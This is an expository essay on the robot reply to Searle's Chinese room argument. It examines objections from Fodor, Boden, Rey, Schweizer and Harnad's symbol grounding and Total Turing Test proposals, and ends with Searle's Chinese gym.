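# The Robot Reply to Searle's Chinese Room Argument

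## What does the robot reply claim, and what is it replying to?

The robot reply is a standard objection to the Chinese room argument, a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the program's answers are. Proponents of the robot reply agree that it isn't enough for a computer that only exchanges text with people outside a room. But they hold that a computer-controlled robot could understand what its words mean if it had sensors to take in its surroundings and limbs to act on them, because the computer's symbols would then be causally connected to the things they stand for.

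### Schank's program and strong AI

Searle took his example from Yale University, where Roger Schank and his colleagues were writing programs that answered questions about stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as the Script Applier Mechanism (SAM), by Schank and Robert Abelson. Searle illustrates its task with a story about a customer who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It comes burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, any reader will answer no, although the answer isn't stated in the story. If instead the customer is delighted with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, the reader will answer yes.

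SAM could do the same. It filled the gaps in the story using a "script", a stored description of the sort of thing people know about restaurants, such as that customers order, eat and then pay. Searle distinguished two views of such programs. He had no objection to the first, which he called weak AI. On this view, a program like SAM is a useful tool for studying the mind because it forces psychologists to state their hypotheses precisely enough to test them. The second, which he called strong AI, is the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind. A proponent of strong AI would say that SAM literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories.

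Searle added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank himself, though Schank had made a similar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 1978 paper in which Schank wrote that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge". In any case, Searle meant his argument to cover every program that simulates human thinking.

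### The room

Searle tests a theory of the mind by imagining his own mind working as the theory describes, so he puts himself in the computer's place. He imagines that he is locked alone in a room. He knows no Chinese, and doubts he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. The people outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. The rules identify each symbol by its shape alone, which is all Searle means by calling the symbols "formal". A third batch comes with more English rules, for which Chinese symbols to hand back when certain shapes appear in it.

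Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch of papers the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call the papers he hands back his answers, and the English rules the program. In time the programmers write such good rules, and he becomes so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The case also includes a comparison that summaries often omit. The same people give him stories and questions in English, and he answers the questions as any English speaker would. To people outside the room, his English and Chinese answers look equally good. But he knows that the customer in the English story ordered a hamburger, while all he knows about the Chinese story is that one squiggle follows another.

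The Stanford Encyclopedia lays out the argument in three lines. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. One counterexample is enough, because the first premise covers anything that runs the program. Since SAM's computer has nothing that the man in the room lacks, Searle concludes that it understands nothing of its stories, in Chinese or in English. He is more careful about the claim that programs explain human understanding. He thinks the room suggests that they have nothing to do with it, but he says he has not demonstrated this.

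The debate relies on three terms from Searle's diagnosis. *Syntax* is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, without regard to meaning. *Semantics* is what the symbols mean or refer to. Searle writes that a computer has syntax but no semantics: if asked what two plus two is, it will print "4", but the numeral means nothing to it. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something. A belief about hamburgers or a desire for one has it, but anxiety with no object does not.

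Some early critics pointed out that the papers in the room are written in Chinese, so the man is handling meaningful symbols whether he knows it or not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Searle answered that the symbols get their meaning from the Chinese speakers outside. He denies that the computer has intentionality of its own. The same standard applies to the robot, whose symbols must mean something to the robot itself, not only to its builders.

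In this argument, understanding is knowing what symbols mean. It differs from consciousness, which is having experience. Searle later restated his conclusion to cover consciousness as well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this change. Someone could consistently think that a program produces understanding without experience.

### The systems reply

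The most common answer to Searle was the systems reply, which he labels "Berkeley". Its supporters admit that the man does not understand Chinese, but they say that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the system as a whole does understand. Searle responds by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the work in his head and can even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

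### The robot reply as Searle words it

The robot reply, in Searle's version, starts from a different kind of program, run by a computer inside a robot. The computer would operate the robot as well as take in and give out symbols, so that the robot does "something very much like" perceiving, walking, hammering nails, eating and drinking. A television camera would let the robot "see", arms and legs would let it "act", and the computer would be its "brain". According to the reply, such a robot, unlike Schank's computer, would have "genuine understanding and other mental states".

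Searle put the quotation marks around "see", "act" and "brain". A supporter of the reply might well leave them off, since the two sides disagree partly about whether the robot really sees. The robot's body is meant to change what the symbols connect to. It could hardly improve the conversation, because the man in the room already answers as well as a native speaker.

Searle tried out his example on various artificial intelligence researchers and labeled each of the common replies with the place it came from. He labeled the robot reply "Yale" but named no author, and Schank's position at Yale is no reason to credit the reply to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the philosophers Margaret Boden, Tim Crane, Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Georges Rey, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and the roboticist Hans Moravec as having endorsed some version of the reply at some point.

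### Why the reply appeals

The word "hamburger" best illustrates the appeal of the robot reply. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen hamburgers, eaten them and perhaps made a few. People can also learn the word from others' talk, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, they understand that talk by relating it to things they know from seeing, making and tasting. SAM had no such experience. Its script linked the symbol for a hamburger to symbols for ordering, eating and paying, and linked those symbols to one another. SAM could work out that the angry customer left his hamburger uneaten, although no hamburger had ever affected SAM in any way.

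The man in the room doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. If someone showed him a hamburger and repeated the word while he tasted it, he would soon learn. A natural conclusion is that the room lacked contact with the world, and that a robot with a camera and hands might learn the word as a child does.

The example does not fully support this natural conclusion. The man would learn from the hamburger because he already has a human capacity for learning what words mean. Searle doubts that a computer with the same hamburger in front of its camera would learn anything.

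Externalism offered a more general reason to take the robot reply seriously. This is the view that what a symbol or thought means depends partly on its causal links to the world, and many philosophers of language were coming to accept it at about the time Searle was presenting his argument. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known illustration in 1981. He imagined a brain in a vat that has never had contact with real objects outside, its nerves wired to a computer that feeds it a virtual world. The brain might think in something that sounded just like English, but Putnam argued that it would not be English, because its word "vat" would not refer to vats, nor its word "brain" to brains. The brain therefore could not even wonder whether it was a brain in a vat.

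A sealed computer seems rather like that brain, since its symbol for a hamburger has no suitable link to hamburgers. An externalist can therefore agree with Searle that internal processing alone does not supply semantics, but add that the right causal connections to the world could supply it, and that a robot has causal connections to the world.

Putnam's case gives the robot reply only limited support, because it is about what is missing when the links are absent. It does not show that adding the links is enough, or that a camera and a motor are links of the right sort, which is the problem Harnad later took up in his work on symbol grounding. Reference also doesn't guarantee understanding. A person can use a chemical's name to refer to it and have almost no idea what it is. Searle himself never accepted the externalist view, and continued to treat meaning as subjective and bound up with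 consciousness.

### What exactly would the body add?

Talk of "giving the computer a body" runs together several things that can come apart.

Present causal links are the simplest. Light from a hamburger on the table reaches the camera and causes the symbol for a hamburger to appear in the computer. A camera bolted to a wall could have this kind of link without having limbs or having learned anything.

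Requiring a robot to have learned to use its symbols is different from requiring those symbols to be linked to objects now. Researchers in developmental robotics, a field that tries to reproduce the way children learn, show a robot an object from several angles while telling it the object's name. This approach emphasizes how the robot came to use the symbol. A history of learning and a present link can each occur without the other. Someone who grew up eating hamburgers and now sits in a dark cell still knows what the word means, though no hamburger is acting on her senses. A robot fresh from the factory, running a copy of another robot's program, might respond correctly to every hamburger it meets without having learned to do so itself.

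The robot can also act. When it picks up a hamburger, turns it over and drops it, it affects the thing its symbol stands for, and its camera records the effects. Crane's version of the reply combines action with learning. Crane suggests that if Searle had not only memorised the rules but also begun to act in the world of Chinese people, he would soon have realised what the symbols meant.

Searle's wording of the reply includes the camera and limbs but leaves out learning, and his robot runs a program that somebody else wrote. The comparison with a child comes from later statements of the reply. So an objection could succeed against the robot Searle describes without applying to one that learns. For example, if understanding requires a history, a newly assembled robot will not understand "hamburger", but its failure would be due to its newness and would tell us little about computers.

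### What the reply concedes and what it denies

Supporters of the robot reply concede that the sealed room does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program in the same isolation would not either. Supporters of the systems reply disagree, because they think the room as it stands already understands. (Rey combined the two replies, attributing understanding to the whole system once it can sense and act.) The concession means giving up strong AI as Searle defined it, since a program that needs a camera and a pair of arms before it can understand is not enough by itself. Searle was quick to point this out, and Crane accepts it openly. But one can give up the idea that a program is sufficient and still believe that thinking consists largely of computation, carried out on symbols that get their meaning from the world.

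Defenders of the robot reply deny that the room's failure to understand extends to every computer. Searle's own position is narrower than people often take it to be. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he allows that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denies that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. A robot has more than a program, so this denial does not yet rule out that a robot could understand.

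The two sides therefore agree that the room lacks something, but Searle thinks it is the causal powers of the brain, while his opponents think it is causal relations between symbols and things in the outside world. To defend his position, Searle needs a separate argument that the camera and limbs contribute nothing to understanding. He tries to provide one by putting the man, still following rules written in English, inside the robot.

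## Does Searle's man inside the robot defeat the reply?

Searle argues that supporters of the robot reply have already given up strong AI. He is right, but this does little to weaken their position. He also argues that a camera and limbs would add nothing to a robot's understanding. This second argument depends on his thought experiment about the man inside the robot.

### What the concession is worth

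Searle writes that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" that thinking is more than handling formal symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. Jerry Fodor, who defended the robot reply, openly agreed in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not enough, in itself, for having that brain's beliefs.

Fodor could agree without giving up his position, because he claimed only that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it also had the right causal links to the world. That can be true even if strong AI is false, just as petrol in a working engine can move a car even though petrol alone can't.

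Some supporters of the reply may have conceded nothing. When Searle discusses a later objection, he describes strong AI as the view that a program "with the right input and output" is sufficient. If the input can be light falling on a camera and the output a moving arm, the robot is just the sort of machine that strong AI was about, but its supporters have abandoned strong AI if the input has to be a string of symbols. They have also made a concession under Searle's usual definition, which doesn't mention input and output.

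### The man in the robot

Searle imagines himself in place of the robot's computer to show that the causal links add nothing. He still receives Chinese symbols and follows rules in English. Unknown to him, some of the symbols come from the robot's television camera, and some that he hands out work the motors in its arms and legs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which the camera's output reaches him as digits on a ticker tape in the corner of the room.

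Suppose there is a hamburger on a table in front of the robot, and a woman asks the robot in Chinese to pick it up. Her words reach the man as shapes on a slip of paper. The camera turns the light from the hamburger into digits, and the tape reads 01101001. The man looks in his book and finds a rule: when the slip has these shapes and the tape has these digits, type 1101. He types it. The digits go to a motor, and the robot's arm reaches out and closes on the hamburger. (A real camera would send him a great many more digits, and he would need far more rules, but it would be more work of the same kind.)

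To the woman, the robot seems to have understood her. The man inside has not seen a hamburger, and he does not know that he has moved an arm or that there is a robot. Searle calls himself the robot's homunculus, after the little man whom some theories of perception place inside the head, but adds that this homunculus doesn't know what is going on.

Searle concludes that neither he, as the man inside, nor the robot has any of the relevant mental states. In his view, the robot simply moves about as a result of its wiring and program. He prefaces this verdict on the robot with "I want to say", and at this point he gives no separate argument for it. He also says that the camera and limbs add nothing to "Schank's original program", although supporters of the reply had asked for a different program. This slip has little effect on his argument, since the man could follow the rules of any program.

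Before Searle put a man inside a robot, Lawrence Davis had imagined a giant robot run by an army of people. He presented it in a 1974 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daniel Dennett described it in print in 1978. Davis was testing functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it is made of. In his robot, telephone lines and offices full of staff play the role that nerve fibres play in a person in pain. If a functionalist theory of pain is true, the robot is in pain whenever the staff's work meets the theory's conditions, even if the staff are bored.

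Davis's case is about pain, which is an experience, and Searle's is about understanding, but the comparison is useful. It would be odd to argue that Davis's robot feels no pain because none of the office staff does, since nobody had suggested that they would. People who find the case absurd object to the idea that the robot itself is in pain. When one man replaces the staff, it becomes easier to jump from a fact about him to a conclusion about the robot.

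### The argument in steps

Set out in full, Searle's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The man in the robot carries out the robot's whole program.
2. His symbols have the same causal links to the world, through the camera and motors, that the computer's symbols would have.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. If the man does not understand Chinese, the robot does not understand Chinese.
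5. So the robot does not understand Chinese, although it has both the program and the causal links.

Step 4, from the man to the robot, is the contested one. Searle had a reason for a similar step in his answer to the systems reply, where the man had the whole system inside him. He can't use that reason here, because the camera, the arm and the chain of causes from the hamburger to the tape are all outside the man, and these are what supporters of the robot reply care about.

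### Would the man learn Chinese?

If Tim Crane is right that Searle would learn the symbols' meanings by acting among Chinese people, step 3 is in doubt. A visitor to Beijing might well learn this way, but the man with the ticker tape is in a different position because he only types digits.

Searle had already answered a suggestion like Crane's in "Intrinsic intentionality" (1980), his response to the commentaries published with his article. Dennett had asked him to suppose that the robot was his own body. Searle replied that the result depends on what the rules let him find out. If a rule told him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up the "squiggle-squiggle" sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant and so begin to learn Chinese. But one can equally well describe a case in which he has no way to attach a meaning to anything, even if the body is his.

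So Crane is right about a man who can see the salt, but not about the man Searle describes. That man might eventually work out what the digits on his tape mean, since they would change in regular ways after he typed. But he would do it by his own ingenuity, so we would learn little from his success about a computer that only followed the rules.

### Is a man the wrong kind of link?

Fodor's commentary, *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980), appeared alongside Searle's article. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, Fodor argued that a robot's symbols need the right causal connections to the world, and that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is not one of them. Searle had shown at most that one kind of connection fails, not that every kind does.

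Fodor's logic is sound, but he needed to explain what is wrong with having the man in the robot. The man sends 1101 to the motor whenever the computer would have, and the arm closes on the same hamburgers. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew what the right connections were, and he spent much of the 1980s and 1990s trying to work them out.

Searle's published reply to Fodor was that the same thought experiment works against any causal link Fodor might choose. Whatever causal connection the symbol for egg foo yung, a Chinese omelette, has to the dish, the man still won't know what the symbol means. To interpret it he would need something more, such as an awareness of the connection, which is already a state with intentionality. Searle concluded that symbols and their causes are not enough for understanding. If the links are only facts about what causes what, they give the symbols no meaning,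 and if they do produce understanding in the agent, that understanding is something in addition to the symbol and its cause.

The first half of the dilemma works only if the man is the agent whose understanding is in question. If the robot is the agent, it doesn't matter what the man makes of the symbol. The second half assumes that the link produces meaning as a further effect, whereas Fodor thought that for a symbol to have meaning is simply for it to have the right link. Similarly, a banknote is genuine because of where it came from, not because of an extra ingredient in the paper. Searle could fairly reply that a banknote doesn't know it is money, and that understanding is a kind of knowing. Their disagreement went beyond robots. In the same response, Searle says that if his brain were in the right state, he could have exactly the experience of seeing a tree when no tree was there, and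 he concludes that the content of the experience comes from the brain and not from the tree.

In a 1991 exchange with Searle, Fodor changed his objection and argued that the man is not running the program at all. On this view, a machine runs a program only if its symbols directly cause what happens next, with no person in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms of his argument, since Fodor was claiming that the man fails to carry out the steps precisely because he sets out to carry them out.

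Searle has the stronger argument here. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand, and he wrote one that played chess. A person who works through it does seem to run the program. Searle had also considered a man wired to produce Chinese answers automatically, without choosing to follow any rule. That man nearly meets Fodor's new condition, yet it is hard to believe that the wiring would teach him Chinese.

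### The man and the whole robot

Margaret Boden accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese and thinks this should be expected. In her view, people see bean sprouts and understand English, but their brains do neither. A brain makes it possible for a person to understand. The man in the robot is doing a brain's job, so Boden thinks it a category mistake to describe the robot's "pseudo-brain" as understanding anything, even English.

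Searle had rejected this way of talking in 1980, when Dennett said that he understood English but his brain didn't. Searle found that as implausible as saying "I digest pizza" while denying that one's stomach does. Dennett returned to the example in a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982. He suggested that the example no longer helps Searle if "digest" is changed to "enjoy", because no part of Searle enjoys the pizza.

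Boden needs only the claim that a whole can do things its parts cannot, so she doesn't have to win the argument about how to talk about brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two cases that illustrate the difference between the man and the robot. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might answer that it sees an old friend. Asked the same in English, the man would say that he sees four walls and a pile of instruction books. And the man would not be guilty of murder if the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo while he followed his rules. These cases show that the man is not the one answering or acting, but they don't show that somebody else is. A runaway lorry can kill people without having a mind and without anyone having meant to kill them.

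In his reply to Dennett's letter, Searle agreed that a system can have properties that its parts lack, but objected that neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. This is a serious challenge to the view that the sealed room understands, because the man there has only more paper around him. It is less damaging to a combination of the systems and robot replies, because the robot also has a camera, an arm and a history of dealing with hamburgers.

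Georges Rey, who combined the replies in this way in 1986, pointed out that the sealed room does not function like a Chinese speaker, who senses and acts as well as talks. In 2002 he described the kind of program he had in mind, which would perceive, draw inferences, make decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world, and translate between Chinese and its own internal code. A machine that only looked up good answers in a conversation manual would not qualify. When critics demand a better program, Searle answers that the man could run that program too and still not understand Chinese. But this answer again relies on the inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the robot.

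Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, argues that the man's lack of understanding doesn't show that the robot lacks it too. The evidence that the robot understands is how it responds to what is in front of it. When the woman asks for the hamburger, the relevant input is her voice and the light reaching the camera, and the output is the movement of the arm. The man has access to none of this. He handles only symbols that pass between parts of the robot, so his ignorance of hamburgers is irrelevant.

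Searle responded that he could internalize the whole robot, as he had done with the room, and in principle do everything that it does, including the work of its sensors and limbs, and still not understand Chinese. Schweizer doubts that this makes sense but grants it for the sake of argument. He then argues that the name "Searle" could mean either the conscious subject, who knows no Chinese, or the entire physical system of body and brain. If Searle is told in Chinese to raise his right hand and hop on his left foot, the conscious subject will have no idea what to do, but the physical system will raise its hand and hop, because by hypothesis it does everything that the robot does. What is true of the conscious subject therefore need not be true of the physical system.

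This example is about ability, and Searle would say that hopping on command is not understanding. Schweizer accepts that a failed counterexample doesn't prove that the robot understands, and he doubts that a newly built robot would mean anything by the word "water". He thinks only that Searle now needs a further argument.

Searle came close to admitting a gap in the inference from the man to the robot. In 1980 the AI researchers Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher accused him of assuming, without argument, that no other mind could depend on his mental processes without his knowing about it. He replied that he didn't assume this and that for all he knew it was false. He said he assumed only that nobody can understand Chinese without knowing what any Chinese words mean. That is surely true, but it applies to the robot as much as to the man, and it doesn't tell us whether the robot knows what any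 Chinese words mean. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't defeat the robot reply. To reach his conclusion about the robot, Searle has to rely on the general claim that handling symbols never produces meaning, whatever the symbols' links to the world.

### The combination reply

Searle also considers a more advanced robot, with a brain-shaped computer in its skull that simulates every synapse of a human brain. The robot behaves exactly as a human being would. According to the combination reply, we would surely have to say that this robot, taken as a whole, has intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up Searle's answer as "zero times three is naught", meaning that because the systems, robot and brain-simulation replies each fail, they also fail together. That would be a poor argument, because things that are each insufficient alone can be sufficient together, as fuel,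 air and a spark are for making a fire.

Searle grants that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit the robot with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Its looks and behaviour would be enough, even if we didn't know about the simulated synapses. But if we then found a man inside, matching meaningless symbols according to rules, Searle thinks we would come to see the robot as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". We had supposed that it had a mind in order to explain its behaviour, and now we could explain the behaviour without one. He contrasts the robot with apes and dogs. We can't make sense of what they do without crediting them with mental states, and we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as us.

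Finding out how something works can be a good reason to change one's mind about it. In the eighteenth century, a chess-playing automaton called the Turk beat opponents across Europe with a human player hidden in its cabinet. Anyone who found him was right to stop crediting the machine with skill at chess, because the skill was his. Finding the man in Searle's robot doesn't give us the same reason to deny that the robot understands Chinese, because the man can't speak Chinese.

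Being able to explain the robot's behaviour without mentioning a mind doesn't show that the robot lacks one. A complete account of a woman's neurons might explain every movement she makes without mentioning her beliefs, and we would not conclude that she has none. Searle would answer that brains are known to cause minds, whereas a program could run on any material. This may be right, but it amounts to saying that running a program can't give a robot a mind, which the case was supposed to help establish. Someone who doesn't already agree could look at the program and think they had learned how the robot understands.

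Searle had accepted in conversation that a computer could have all of the brain's "control powers", meaning that it could run a human body in all its activities. In his 1982 letter, Dennett asked what other powers of the brain could matter, and where their effects would show up if not in behaviour. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on different principles, so a robot might behave just like a person yet have no mental states.

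The comparison shows that similar behaviour can have different causes, but both locomotives really pull the train. If understanding is like pulling a train, the robot may do it too, by unusual means, but if it is more like burning coal, a process inside the engine, the robot's behaviour doesn't settle whether it understands. Searle clearly thinks of the mind in the second way, as something that goes on inside the brain. But the examples he gives Dennett, feeling thirsty and having a visual experience, are forms of consciousness. One could agree with him that the robot never feels thirsty and still think it knows what "hamburger" means.

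## Can sensors give symbols their meaning?

Jerry Fodor held that a robot's symbols would have meaning if they had the right causal links to the world, but he could not say which links were right. Stevan Harnad tried to describe the right links, and argued that a man inside the robot could not take over all of them without coming to see what the robot sees.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

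In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters, and she never learns what any of them means. Harnad calls this task difficult but not hopeless, because people have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes in much the same way. They managed it because they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world.

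In the harder version, she has to learn Chinese as her first language from the same dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that a computer that only handles symbols is in much the same position. Schank's program was like a small dictionary of this kind, because its symbols were linked only to one another.

The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself, not only to the people who interpret them. People can find a consistent meaning in everything a well-designed program does, but they can do the same with a book, and nobody thinks a book understands its own words.

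### Why adding a camera is not enough

Many researchers thought of the mind as a self-contained symbol system that needed only cameras and other devices connecting it to the world in order to "see" what its symbols stood for. Harnad replies that this "trivializes" the problem, because the hard part is picking out the things the symbols refer to. He points out that if every word in a dictionary's definitions were already connected to the right things in the world, we would hardly need the definitions.

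In Searle's robot, the man receives digits on a ticker tape, and whoever wrote his rules had already worked out which digits come from hamburgers. No single string of digits would identify a hamburger in a real kitchen, since a hamburger looks different from above, in dim light or half eaten, and an empty bun can look much like a full one. Harnad proposes a way for a system to work out for itself which inputs come from hamburgers.

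### From "horse" to "zebra"

Harnad starts from two human abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is the ability to tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. Identification is the ability to recognise an animal as a horse and not a mule or a donkey. A person can discriminate between two things without knowing what either is.

For discrimination, he proposes *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the shapes horses cast on the retina. They are analog, meaning they preserve the shape of the original pattern instead of encoding it in arbitrary symbols. To compare two horses, the system lays one copy over the other and registers how far they differ, without anyone inside having to look at the copies.

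A system can't identify things by their icons alone, because there are far too many icons and they blend into one another. To tell horses from mules, for example, it needs *categorical representations*, which are icons reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from the things the system might confuse with them. Some of the detectors for these features may be innate, but Harnad expects most to be learned. He suggests that a neural network, which learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units, could find the features. It would receive icons along with feedback about their names, and adjust its connections until it named the icons correctly.

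At this stage the system can produce the name "horse" when a horse is present, but Harnad does not think the name means anything yet. It is only a label in what he calls an "inert taxonomy". To be a symbol it has to combine with other names into descriptions. Suppose the system has learned "horse" and "stripes" in the way just described. It can then define a new word without any new sensory learning:

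"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra but could recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra from the definition "a horse with stripes". The new word is grounded through the old ones, and Harnad thinks the rest of a language could be built in the same way. This explains how people can learn so many words from talk alone, provided they have learned some words through direct experience.

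The definition of a zebra as a horse with stripes is only a working rule, since a horse painted with stripes would satisfy it. Harnad requires only that the features resolve the confusions a system has met so far, and a system that had been fooled by painted horses could look for better ones. It is less clear how far the method extends to words such as "justice" or "seven", whose instances don't look alike. Somebody would have to produce definitions that connect these words to sensory ones, possibly through many steps.

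### The transducer argument

A transducer turns one physical form into another, as a camera's sensor turns light into electrical signals. An effector, such as a motor, acts on the world. Harnad (1989) argued in *Minds, Machines and Searle* that a model of the mind with nonsymbolic parts is immune to the Chinese room argument.

Harnad's reason depends on why he thinks the argument works against a computer. Ordinarily nobody can check whether another being has a mind, because nobody can become that being. But if a mind were only a running program, Searle could become it by running the program himself, and he can report that he understands no Chinese. In *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors* (1990), Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". Searle can check for another mind this way only if he himself does everything that is supposed to produce it. He can do this with a program, so Harnad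 sides with him against the systems reply when it is used to defend the room.

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) then applies the same test to a robot, asking whether it really sees or only behaves as if it did. For Searle's argument to work here, he must do everything that goes on inside the robot and still not see. If he takes only the sensors' output, he leaves out part of the robot, so it is no surprise that he sees nothing. If he does the sensors' work as well, he has to look at the objects himself, and so he sees them.

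Searle can't avoid the choice by calculating what the sensors would do, because calculating a sensor's response to light doesn't detect any light, just as simulating a furnace doesn't heat a house.

In Searle's original version, the man in the robot replaced only its computer, which Searle treated as the only part that might understand. Harnad thinks the candidate for understanding is the whole robot, including its sensors. In his summary for a talk at Rutgers University, posted by the user chandros as *Seminar* (1987), he complained that earlier robot replies had added a body as an arbitrary requirement. He thought he had found a principled reason to require one, because no program can perform transduction by itself.

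The argument blocks one way of showing that the robot lacks a mind, but it doesn't show that the robot has one. It is also about seeing, and a man could see the hamburger without knowing the Chinese word for it. Harnad moves from seeing to understanding because he regards "Does it really see?" and "Does it really understand?" as two ways of asking whether something has a mind. Anyone who thinks a system could understand without having experiences needs a further reason to make that move.

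### The Total Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if people who exchanged typed messages with it could not tell it from a person. Harnad objects that people can do far more than exchange messages. His Total Turing Test requires a robot that can do everything people can do with objects and other people, so well that people can't tell its performance from a human's. The robot has to recognise and handle things as well as talk about them, and keep this up for a lifetime, but it doesn't have to look human.

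He prefers this test for two reasons. We judge that other people have minds by how they behave, so it would be unfair to hold a robot that behaves just as they do to a higher standard. He also thought it unlikely that a machine could discuss the world indefinitely from "hearsay" alone, a guess that language models have since put in doubt.

In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle says that the new test repeats the old one's mistake of confusing how we find out that something has a mind with what having a mind consists in. Harnad denies this in his reply, *Harnad responds*. He accepts that no test could guarantee that a robot has a mind, not even one that compared it with a person neuron by neuron.

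Hauser (1993) raises a different problem in *Reaping the Whirlwind*. Harnad says that private experience is the only evidence of consciousness, and that behaviour doesn't make it even probable. If so, Hauser argues, adding more behaviour to the test can't make it a better test for consciousness. This seems right. Harnad's better defence of the test is that it helps us choose between theories. Many wrong designs can play chess or answer questions about restaurants, just as many wrong laws of motion would fit a few objects in a few situations. The more a model has to do, the fewer wrong designs will pass. But this is a reason to think the test would identify the mechanism behind human abilities, which may or may not be what produces experience.

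### Taking over everything behind the sensors

Searle answered the transducer argument by again imagining himself inside the robot, which this time announces in Chinese that it has just seen a big fat Buddha. He says that neither he nor the robot has seen anything, and that a transducer's output is still only symbols.

The inference from the man to the robot is no better supported here than it was in 1980. But Searle has a new case for anyone who insists that the sensors must be part of him. He imagines that damage to his visual cortex has left him totally blind, but the light-sensitive cells in his eyes still work and the robot uses them as its sensors. He is now doing both the transducing and the symbol processing, and he still doesn't see. If Harnad says that something is still missing, Searle thinks the theory becomes trivial, because it amounts to saying that anything exactly like Searle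 would have a mind.

The case of the blind man shows that being the sensors is not enough for seeing, so Harnad was too quick to say that Searle "would in fact be seeing". The case is a weaker objection to the robot Harnad had in mind, in which analog processing continues behind the sensors, in the icons and feature detectors. A man with working eyes who handles only symbols after that does not do most of this processing. This point is not trivial, since a machine could compare shapes by analog means without being a copy of Searle's brain.

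How much the man leaves out depends on how the robot works. If it is a digital computer with a camera attached, he can take over everything except a thin layer of light-sensitive material, and it is hard to believe that understanding depends on this layer. Harnad expected a robot that passed his test to do most of its work nonsymbolically. Answering the AI researcher Patrick Hayes in *Harnad responds*, he made the bolder claim that to a great extent "we are (sensorimotor) transducers" and that thinking stops when their activity does. He also admitted that a digital camera is grounded in a trivial sense, since light fixes its internal states, but said that this was no reason to credit it with beliefs.

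Harnad's view that thinking is largely nonsymbolic is a hypothesis about brains and future robots, and the transducer argument doesn't establish it. The argument shows that the outermost layer can't be pure symbol manipulation. From this he infers only that the inner layers don't have to be symbolic, which is correct, but they still could be.

Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism* (1990), denied that real sensors were needed. A computer could simulate the robot, the room and the chair in it, and feed the robot's program exactly the signals that real sensors would send. Dyer also pointed out that every circuit in a computer is a transducer. Harnad replied that a simulated environment gives only simulated grounding, as a simulated aeroplane gives only simulated flight, and that a computer's circuits don't connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Harnad has the better case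 on reference, because a program that has dealt only with simulated chairs has no causal link to real ones. But if the same program were moved into a real robot, it would immediately behave as though it had long experience of real chairs. Harnad would have to say whether it was grounded at once or only after interacting with some real chairs. His Total Turing Test, which measures what a robot can do and not how it came to do it, suggests that it would be grounded at once.

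### Neural networks and the Chinese gym

Harnad proposed using neural networks to learn categories, but most neural networks are programs that simulate the connected units on an ordinary digital computer. Such a simulation is still symbol manipulation, as Harnad and Searle agreed. Harnad illustrated this with three rooms. The first contains a real network of units working in parallel, the second contains a computer simulating it step by step, and the third contains Searle carrying out the simulation by hand. Searle understands no Chinese, so the simulation in the second room doesn't produce understanding either. If the network in the first room does, it must be because of a physical property that the simulation lacks, and Harnad saw no independent reason to think that this property was working in parallel.

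This creates a problem for Harnad's own robot. If a digital simulation learns to pick out horses, Searle could do that part by hand too, leaving little more than the sensors and icons as the nonsymbolic part of the robot. The camera would still connect the symbol "horse" to horses. *Grounding analog computers*, a commentary on Harnad's work, argues that states get their meaning from their relation to the physical environment, whether they vary continuously or in steps. On this view, symbols can still be grounded, but the robot loses much of its protection against Searle's argument.

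Searle used a different case, the Chinese gym, against networks that are not simulations. A crowd in a gymnasium acts out the network by passing messages to one another, and Searle finds it out of the question that the gym understands anything. In another version of *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) has the gym act out the effects of cocaine. Messenger boys play the molecules of a neurotransmitter, desks play the receptors, and "wicked witches" play the cocaine and push the boys away from the desks. He says nobody would think that the gym as a whole feels high.

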